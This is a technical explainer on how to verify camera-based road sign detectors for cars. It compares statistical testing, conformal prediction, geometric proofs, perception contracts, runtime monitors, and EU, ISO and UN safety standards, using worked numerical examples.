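A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 56 centimetres between two frames at 25 frames per second. In that time, the image of a stop sign 30 metres away widens from 13.3 to 13.6 pixels. If low sun, a dirty lens or faded paint makes the detector miss the sign in one frame, the cause is normally still there in the next.

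Suppose that 1,320 frames come from 20 approaches to different signs, with 66 frames each, and that the detector finds a sign in either all 66 frames or none. The frames then amount to only 20 independent tests. If the detector finds every sign, the upper bound on its miss rate is 13.9 percent, about 60 times weaker than the bound from 1,320 independent frames. Real detectors fall somewhere between full dependence and full independence, but the frames alone do not show where.

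Counting each approach as a single test avoids this problem. It also measures whether the car recognises the sign in time, which is what matters to the driver. Two detectors can each miss 10 percent of all frames and still differ greatly in safety. A detector that misses scattered frames still finds every sign, only a moment later, but if it misses every frame in one approach out of ten, the car drives through one stop sign in ten.

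In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 images from roughly 90-minute videos of 41 French railway lines. They chose images at least 5 seconds apart so that no two would show the same signal. Images from one video can still share the same weather, camera and style of signal. To test how a detector performs on a new line, an engineer would have to keep all the images from some lines out of the training and calibration data.

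The way they chose frames may also make a miss rate measured on their collection too low. They ran an existing detector over the videos with a low confidence threshold, kept the frames in which it found something, and labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. A signal that this detector missed entered the collection only if the detector found something else in the same frame, so the collection probably contains too few of the most difficult signals.

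### Conditions outside the sample

The binomial limit applies only to the conditions from which the engineer drew the tests. If every test took place in sunshine, even a million tests without a miss would give no upper limit on the miss rate in fog.

A sample with the right mixture of conditions can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5 percent of approaches to signs happen at night, and the detector misses 20 percent of signs at night but none by day. Its overall miss rate is 1 percent, but the rate for a driver who travels mainly at night would be close to 20 percent.

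Testing each condition separately reveals such differences but requires far more tests. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of ten conditions, with 95 percent confidence that all ten limits hold, an engineer can require 99.5 percent confidence for each one. This takes about 53,000 tests per condition without a miss, or 530,000 in total. Ten conditions would still only crudely divide the combinations of light, weather, sign type, distance and background on a road.

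A smoothing certificate avoids this sampling problem because the program generates the random noise from a known distribution. Nobody knows the exact distribution of the pictures a car will take over the next ten years, because signs fade, road authorities introduce new designs, and drivers take their cars to other countries. A software update can also change which signs the detector misses, so earlier results no longer put an upper limit on the new version's miss rate.

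### Conformal prediction

A binomial test gives a bound on the error rate of a fixed detector. In conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses a target error rate and uses labelled pictures to adjust the detector's output until it meets the target. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to detectors that draw boxes.

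Such a detector reports only the boxes whose confidence, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false detections. To choose it, the engineer takes n labelled pictures, the calibration set. For each picture i and threshold t, let Lᵢ(t) be the share of the signs in the picture that the detector misses. The engineer then uses the highest threshold that satisfies

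(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target rate. The extra 1 stands for the next picture on the road and assumes the worst case, that the detector misses every sign in it.

Suppose there are 99 calibration pictures with one sign each, and the target miss rate is 10 percent. At a threshold of 0.40 the detector misses 9 signs, and (9 + 1)/100 is 10 percent. At 0.45 it misses 10 signs, which gives 11 percent. If no threshold between the two keeps the misses at 9, the engineer uses 0.40.

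The proof treats the next picture as the 100th member of the same collection. If the engineer already knew the correct answers for all 100 pictures, she could choose the highest threshold that keeps the average miss share at or below 10 percent. If every order of the pictures is equally likely, the next picture is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected miss share at that threshold equals the average. The real threshold is based on 99 pictures and a worst-case assumption about the 100th, so it is never higher than the hypothetical one. Its expected miss share is therefore also at most 10 percent.

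The proof works for any detector, however bad, and for any number of calibration pictures. But the guarantee is an average over the random choice of both the next picture and the calibration pictures, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a detector that misses more than 10 percent. Andéol and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not apply to any particular picture either.

This weaker form of guarantee needs fewer pictures. When the detector misses nothing in n calibration pictures, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 pictures. The binomial test required 29,956 because it also provides 95 percent confidence in the individual detector. With 9,999 faultless tests, it would show only that the detector's miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence.

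### What the calibration covers

The 2025 method calibrates the confidence threshold, a margin that the program adds around every reported box, and a list of possible classes for each object. The margin cannot help if the detector reports no box, so the permitted error for location must be at least the permitted error for the confidence step plus 1/(n + 1).

The exact definition of an error matters. In the main examples for the confidence step, Andéol and colleagues compare only the number of reported boxes with the number of real objects. If a picture contains one stop sign and the detector draws one box around a litter bin, no error is counted. The later steps measure whether the enlarged box covers the sign and whether the list includes the sign's class. For a sign detector, it would be clearer to define an error from the start as a sign without a correct box, as in the formula above.

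In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a report on work in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) repeated four of the experiments on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, using half for calibration and half for testing. They measured error rates between 8.3 and 10.0 percent, against a total target of 10 percent. But the lists of possible classes averaged about 40 names or more in three of the four experiments. A list that long can include the right answer and still be too broad for a car to determine whether it is approaching a stop sign.

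They also found that their enlarged boxes were much smaller than the published ones, most likely because a bug in the original program misplaces boxes when it processes several pictures together. In one experiment on a smaller set of pictures, processing eight at a time instead of one increased the average enlargement from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The published error rate for that experiment was still 4.9 percent, against a target of 5 percent, probably because the calibration compensated for the bug by making the boxes larger. An error rate close to the target is therefore weak evidence that the detector is good.

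### Results for railway signals and bad weather

In their railway study, Andéol and colleagues set a target error rate of 10 percent. For detectors without further training, they used 1,914 pictures for calibration and 1,500 for testing. For detectors that they trained further on railway signals, they used 1,000 pictures for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

One set of experiments calibrated the box margins only for signals that the detector had found. The enlarged boxes completely covered between 92 and 100 percent of these signals. Missed signals did not count, so a detector that found only the easiest signals could do very well.

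The other experiments included all signals. The error rates, meaning the share of signals that the enlarged boxes did not completely cover, were between 9 and 12 percent. A rate of 12 percent is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee concerns the average over many calibration sets. Two of the three detectors used without further training could not reach the target with any margin, because they found nothing in too many pictures at the fixed confidence threshold of 0.3.

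With the margin it needed to succeed, the worst detector's boxes were about 14 times as wide and high as the originals, so a box of 10 × 20 pixels would grow to about 140 × 280. A box that large can meet the definition of success while showing little about where the signal is. The best detector's boxes had to grow by a factor of about 2.5. The study did not limit false detections.

Taylor and colleagues calibrated the confidence threshold instead of the margin, and studied the effect of changes in weather. They used a standard YOLO detector without retraining it. Their pictures came from DAWN, which contains about 1,000 road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and BDD100K, a large collection of driving pictures. The objects were vehicles, two-wheelers and people, so the figures do not transfer directly to signs. They aimed to miss at most 20 percent of the objects.

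| Test pictures | Calibration pictures | Objects missed | False detections per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All weather types together | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each weather type | Same weather type | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Night | within the target | 43–117 |

The results agree with the theory when the calibration and test pictures come from the same conditions. With around 100 calibration pictures, the average miss rate should be between about 18 and 20 percent, and it was for all four weather types. But when all weather types shared one threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the target in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the data.

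At night, the detector met the target only at a threshold so low that it produced up to 117 false detections per picture, too many for a car to brake for. Stricter targets may be impossible at any threshold, because the detector missed 11 to 18 percent of the objects even when Taylor and colleagues accepted boxes with a confidence of only 0.001.

Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried programs that estimate the weather from the camera, but these could not reliably identify fog. A car that used the clear-weather threshold in fog would lose the guarantee just when misses became more likely.

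They propose a different control, in which the user chooses how many false detections, λ, to accept to avoid one miss. The program then keeps every box whose estimated probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 percent for λ = 10. But the accuracy of these estimates also depends on the conditions. Among boxes in fog with an estimate close to 9.1 percent, 17 percent were real objects. The program had learned its estimates from BDD100K, and they were too low for boxes in fog, so it discarded some that it should have kept.

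Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe the same weakness in systems that predict how pedestrians and other cars will move. They write that conformal guarantees no longer hold once the environment differs from the one that supplied the data. They use a generative model to produce data for new environments and widen the predictions to allow for that model's errors, a method they tested in a simulator. For a road sign detector, someone would still have to show how far the generated pictures could differ from real ones.

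### The European test for speed limit recognition

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the European Union's official test for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns the driver or slows the car when it goes too fast. The regulation has applied since July 2022, and an amendment of June 2023 left the test rules described here unchanged. The car may use a camera, an electronic map or both to recognise the limit. The test does not cover stop signs.

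In the part of the test that examines individual signs, an independent testing organisation chooses at least three different signs that show a number, including an electronic one, and makes sure that the car's map does not already contain them. The car drives past each sign in the middle of its lane, faster than the sign allows. To pass, the car must display the correct limit for every sign no later than 2 seconds after driving past it.

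The test conditions are favourable. The signs must be undamaged and uncovered, with only one in view at a time, and the driver must have a clear view of each for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. A similar test covers signs without a valid number, such as the sign that ends a speed limit. For all other signs in the official catalogue, the manufacturer only has to provide documents showing that the car meets the requirements.

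Three faultless tests are very weak statistical evidence. Even if the three signs are a random sample, the tests only limit the failure rate to at most 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. A system that recognised only 80 percent of such signs would pass all three about half the time. The tests can show that the function works under good conditions, but not that its failure rate is low.

The other main part is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 percent of the distance must be in darkness. The testers may stop after 300 kilometres if the result has become stable. To pass, the car must have the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the total distance and at least 80 percent of the distance on each type of road.

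A car can therefore have the wrong limit for 40 kilometres and still pass. The measure also gives little weight to short restrictions. A car that misses a temporary sign for 500 metres of roadworks loses only 0.125 percent of the distance, even though that sign may matter more for safety than one at the start of a 30-kilometre stretch of motorway, where a miss can lose 7.5 percent.

The drive measures the complete system, so a good map can make up for a camera that misses signs. This is reasonable for a test of speed assistance, but the 90 percent figure is therefore not a recognition rate for the camera. The manufacturer, the testers and the authority also agree on the route in advance. The European Commission prohibits extreme choices of route and requires the manufacturer to document how the car performs in other member states. The route is still not a random sample of European roads,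 so the result can't be used to calculate a binomial limit for all of Europe.

### Tests of altered signs on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether printed patterns that make research detectors overlook a sign also work on the systems in cars people can buy. They presented the paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at a security conference in February 2025. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign with four production cars from the model years 2023 and 2024. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign.

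With unaltered signs, the cars succeeded in all 15 runs, three for each combination. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 18 percent. The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions, as all of them took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour and without other traffic.

For the altered signs, they tested three published methods, each in two versions, on the five combinations. In 28 of the 30 cases, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, it failed in all three runs. The failure rate was therefore 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original studies of research detectors.

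These results show that some production systems have a repeatable weakness, but they do not show that the other cars are safe. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent in that case. The cars' software is secret, so the methods were designed against other detectors. Someone who could study a car's own detector might find a more effective pattern.

Memory may explain part of the difference between research detectors and cars. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, but the fourth did not.

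A car that remembers detections is less likely to miss a sign but more likely to report one that is not there. Suppose a car makes ten independent attempts to recognise a sign during an approach, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If it remembers its first success, it misses the sign only about once in 1,000 approaches. But if something that is not a sign has a 1 percent chance of triggering a false detection on each attempt, the chance of at least one false detection in ten attempts is 9.6 percent, and the car then remembers the mistake. Attempts in a real approach are not independent, so memory will usually reduce misses by less than in this example.

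An error rate for single frames cannot predict how a complete car will behave. Wang and colleagues judged success by what the car displayed when the driver needed the information. For speed limits, this was when the car passed the sign, because the three cars did not display a new limit before then.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four and included the fifth brand to conceal which cars they had tested. Other models from the same brands may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much lower.

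## Weighing proof against testing

A geometric proof covers every pose in the pose region, but only for pictures that satisfy its assumptions. A statistical test uses real pictures, including ones with dirt and glare, but covers only the conditions that occur in the sample. The table compares the two for a road sign detector.

| | Geometric proof | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Poses | Every pose in the region | Sampled poses, so rare ones may be absent |
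| Images | Ideal images with a limited number of wrong pixels | Real pictures |
| Signs | One flat sign of known shape | Every type of sign in the sample |
| Result for misses | None while the assumptions hold | An upper limit on the rate, at a stated confidence |
| False detections | No published proof for scenes with clutter | An upper limit from pictures without signs |
| Main risks | A broken assumption, or a mistake in the proof or program | An unlucky sample, or a road that differs from it |

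Testing a detector on 1,000 real pictures can reveal that it misses faded signs, which the geometric model leaves out, while a proof can rule out misses at camera angles that no one tested.

### Combining a proof with a count of violations

An engineer can combine the two by counting how often real pictures break the assumptions of a proof. Call each such picture a violation. If a detector cannot miss while its assumptions hold, every miss is also a violation, so

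miss rate ≤ violation rate.

Suppose 1,000 independent frames, each showing a sign from a pose in the region, include 3 violations. If the true violation rate were 0.77 percent, 1,000 such frames would contain 3 or fewer violations only 5 percent of the time. The violation rate and the miss rate are therefore both at most about 0.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The engineer can make this count without knowing the camera's true pose. With a noise budget of n pixels, the engineer needs to find some pose in the region whose ideal image differs from the picture in at most n pixels, because the detector must then report "present". If the search finds no such pose, the engineer counts a violation. An incomplete search may lead the engineer to count too many violations, which makes the limit more conservative but still valid.

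The noise limit is useful only if frames rarely exceed it. On a busy street, a proof that treats clutter as noise would be of little use with a limit of 1 percent of the picture, because trees and cars would exceed it in almost every frame. A higher limit reduces the number of violations but makes the detector accept more objects that are not signs. The engineer therefore has to set the limit before counting violations and measure false detections separately.

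The detector of Santa Cruz and colleagues does not yet qualify for this method, because their proof that it never misses a sign is invalid. They also do not report how many violations occurred in their 1,320 real frames.

### The objection that counting misses is simpler

The engineer could ignore the proof and count misses on the same 1,000 frames. Every miss is a violation, so there can be at most 3 misses.

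| Misses in 1,000 frames | Limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.77% |

The direct count never gives a higher limit than the count of violations, and when the detector misses nothing, the direct count's limit is less than half as high. The direct count also takes less work, because the engineer only has to know that each picture contains a sign. For the overall miss rate under the test conditions, the objection is correct and the proof adds nothing.

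### What the proof still adds

The proof helps with poses that are rare in the test sample. Suppose oblique views in a certain range make up 1 in 10,000 frames. A sample of 1,000 frames has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, so testing will usually fail to expose a detector that misses every sign from these angles. With a proof, the detector can miss a sign from these angles only if the image violates one of the proof's assumptions.

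The proof can also carry a result over to roads with a different mix of poses. Divide the pose region into groups. Let wₖ be the share of frames on the new road that come from group k, and vₖ the violation rate in that group. Then

miss rate on the new road ≤ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ.

If violations do not depend on pose, every vₖ equals the same rate v. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is also v, and the limit of 0.8 percent still holds for any mix of poses.

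Counting misses on test frames can overlook failures at rare poses, which may be more common on another road. Suppose a detector misses signs only in a group of poses that makes up 0.2 percent of the test frames, and misses every sign in that group. It has a 13.5 percent chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a miss. If the same group makes up 20 percent of the frames on a new road, the detector will miss the sign in all of those frames.

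Violations probably depend somewhat on pose. At half a metre, the slow-vehicle sign looks twice as tall as at one metre, so a 3-pixel misalignment makes about 2,280 pixels wrong instead of 1,140, which leaves much less of a 3,072-pixel budget for other noise. Glare also depends on the camera's direction. An engineer can allow for some dependence by proving or measuring how much the violation rate varies. For example, if no group has more than five times the test's average violation rate, the limit for any new mix is five times 0.77 percent, or about 3.9 percent.

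Another advantage is that the count of violations remains valid for a new version of the detector if that version has a proof under the same assumptions. Whether a frame is a violation depends on the picture, the sign and the budget, but not on the detector. A count of misses applies only to the version that was tested.

Testing can expose mistakes in a proof. If the detector misses a sign in a frame that satisfies all the assumptions, the proof or the program must contain an error.

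### Disagreement about formal guarantees

Santa Cruz and colleagues argue that a deterministic bound gives stronger assurance for safety-critical systems than a probabilistic one, because it covers every pose in the region. Hu, Liu and Zhao also consider probabilistic certificates too weak for safety-critical uses. Santa Cruz and colleagues add that the usual bounds in machine learning apply only to the training samples. This understates what statistics can show, since binomial and conformal limits also apply to new pictures from the same source as the sample. Their weakness is that the pictures on the road may come from a different source.

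In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues are more sceptical about verifying perception. They point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly which output each image should produce. A verifier therefore has no clear specification to check the network against. They also consider deep networks too large and complicated for existing verification tools.

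A flat sign of known shape is a partial exception, because geometry supplies a specification. But it specifies ideal black-and-white images, and real pictures may not resemble them closely enough. Chow and colleagues met a similar problem when they checked proposed lane lines against camera images. Their check failed when a line had faded or when queuing cars hid it. They suggest that self-driving cars may need better road markings.

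They do not consider testing sufficient either. By their figures, it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. They call statistical testing the gold standard for many products because it does not depend on how the designers worked. For the same reason, testers cannot use knowledge of the design to support the safety claim or to focus on the weakest parts.

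A proof rules out errors within its assumptions, such as missing a sign seen from an unusual angle, but not errors outside them, such as missing a sign because a branch is in the way. The dispute therefore depends largely on which kind of error is more common on real roads.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract combines proof with testing. The engineer proves that the vehicle is safe if its perception stays within stated limits, then uses data to check those limits. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the contract as a function M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible perception outputs. This set must contain the actual outputs for at least some of the environments in which the system operates. The engineer then shows that the controller keeps the vehicle within a safe set of states for every output in M(x).

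For a car approaching a stop sign, x could be the distance to the sign. Suppose the contract allows "present" or "absent" beyond 30 metres but only "present" at 30 metres or less. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 26.2 metres to stop. At 25 frames per second, waiting for the next frame adds at most 0.6 metres. The car therefore stops with about 3 metres to spare, whatever the detector reported beyond 30 metres.

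This part of the argument is a proof about the car. An engineer can separately test whether the detector meets the contract by looking for an "absent" within 30 metres. The contract also shows which errors matter. For example, a miss at 60 metres does not affect the result.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied this approach to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to refine a contract. It identifies conditions under which the aircraft can land safely and others that might make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

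*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the function's direction with an inverse contract, which takes the value the perception system reports and returns a bound on its error. If the system reports a distance of 30 metres and the contract bounds the error at 2 metres, the controller can brake as if the sign were 28 metres away.

Santa Cruz and colleagues criticise the guarantees from perception contracts as "probabilistic and non-compositional". The first criticism applies when the limits come from data, because a finite sample may not contain the worst output. The second is that guarantees for separate parts do not combine into one for the whole system. This is harder to accept, since Li and colleagues use contracts to connect tests of perception with a safety proof for the whole system. A certified detector could strengthen such a contract by replacing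 the data with a proof for every pose in the region.

### Checks while the car is driving

A car can also check evidence or assumptions as it drives. In certified control, an architecture from Chow and colleagues, a large, unverified controller proposes an action and supplies a certificate, which is a small package of sensor data that supports the action. A separate program, the monitor, checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. The monitor can be much simpler than the controller because checking evidence is often much easier than finding it.

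In one experiment, a model car had to decide whether the lane ahead was clear while confetti fell in front of its laser scanner to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the laser points that came from confetti, and the monitor checked whether the remaining points covered the lane densely enough. When the controller wrongly removed points from a thin obstacle, the monitor rejected the certificate because of the gap this left. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231.

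Camera evidence proved harder. For lane lines, the monitor checked that the two lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the picture, but a bright reflection on a barrier could in principle pass all these checks. Chow and colleagues therefore added laser points to the certificate so the monitor could also check that the lines lay on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape on a raised platform, the monitor rejected the false lane.

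Stop signs present a different difficulty because the dangerous action is to keep driving. To justify keeping going, the controller would have to show that no stop sign is in view, which requires ruling out every pose in the region.

Checking the assumptions of a proof is also difficult, because a picture in which glare hides the sign may look like an empty road. Too little light, too much noise and dead pixels are easier to recognise. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, describes a program that rejects pictures with these problems. The car can then switch to a safe mode.

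Such a check can lower the combined limit. If it catches 2 of the 3 violations in the earlier example, one violation in 1,000 frames goes unnoticed. The rate of unnoticed violations is then at most 0.47 percent at 95 percent confidence, and so is the rate of unnoticed misses. The engineer must choose the check before seeing these frames and also measure how often it raises a needless alarm.

Successive frames provide another check. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest combining the certified set of poses from each frame with a prediction of the camera's movement. If the certified radius is valid and the sets do not overlap after allowing for this movement, at least one frame must have violated an assumption. The radius for the slow-vehicle sign is 434 millimetres, so the check would detect an error only if two position estimates disagreed by more than 867 millimetres.

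### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the main international document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It describes how to build a convincing argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk, with sections on categories of evidence, quantitative targets, virtual and physical testing, and measures during operation.

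According to Hawkins, developers must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and give confidence that it has no unintended functions. They must test the components and the complete system, and each component test must have pass or fail criteria. The verification requirements he lists make testing compulsory but do not mention formal proof.

Hawkins applies the document to a stop sign detector. He derives requirements for single frames from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. When a stop sign is on the car's path within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95 percent of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. With the 640 × 480 camera from the earlier sections, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans only 5 pixels at 80 metres, too few for a useful geometric proof.

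The target is a rate for single frames, so a detector could meet it and still miss one sign in twenty throughout the approach. Hawkins's requirement for false detections is ambiguous. It may forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99 percent, or it may allow a false detection in up to 1 percent of frames, which would mean up to 15 a minute at 25 frames per second.

The detector must also stay accurate across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and obstruction, including when the sign is half hidden. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible. Showing a detection rate above 95 percent for one combination, at 95 percent confidence, takes 59 independent tests without a miss. Doing this for every combination would take about 102,000 tests, roughly twice the number of images in Hawkins's example. The published geometric proofs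 do not cover half-hidden signs.

Hawkins includes some formal evidence. People who did not develop the detector create the verification data, and DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, examines the effect of haze. The selected detector reaches the required average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This average is measured on test images, so it does not prove that the detector will work on every image with that much haze.

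ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has broken, such as when a working camera cannot recognise a sign in fog. Hawkins uses it with the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to derive safety requirements. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, developers must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, but they can largely choose their own verification methods.

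The United Nations adopted international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. It covers automated driving and does not replace the European test for speed assistance.

The UN rules also differ from that test. The official meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) say the draft relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary written before the rules were adopted, adds that manufacturers must show the system is at least as safe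 as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or assessor can review.

Testing remains part of the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a companion set of global technical rules that calls for virtual, track and road tests. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.

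None of these requirements makes a formal proof mandatory, but a manufacturer could include one in a safety case. The manufacturer might claim that a certified detector does not miss stop signs when the camera pose is within a stated region. The proof would support this claim only together with evidence that the renderer matches the real camera and that images from the road rarely violate the proof's assumptions.
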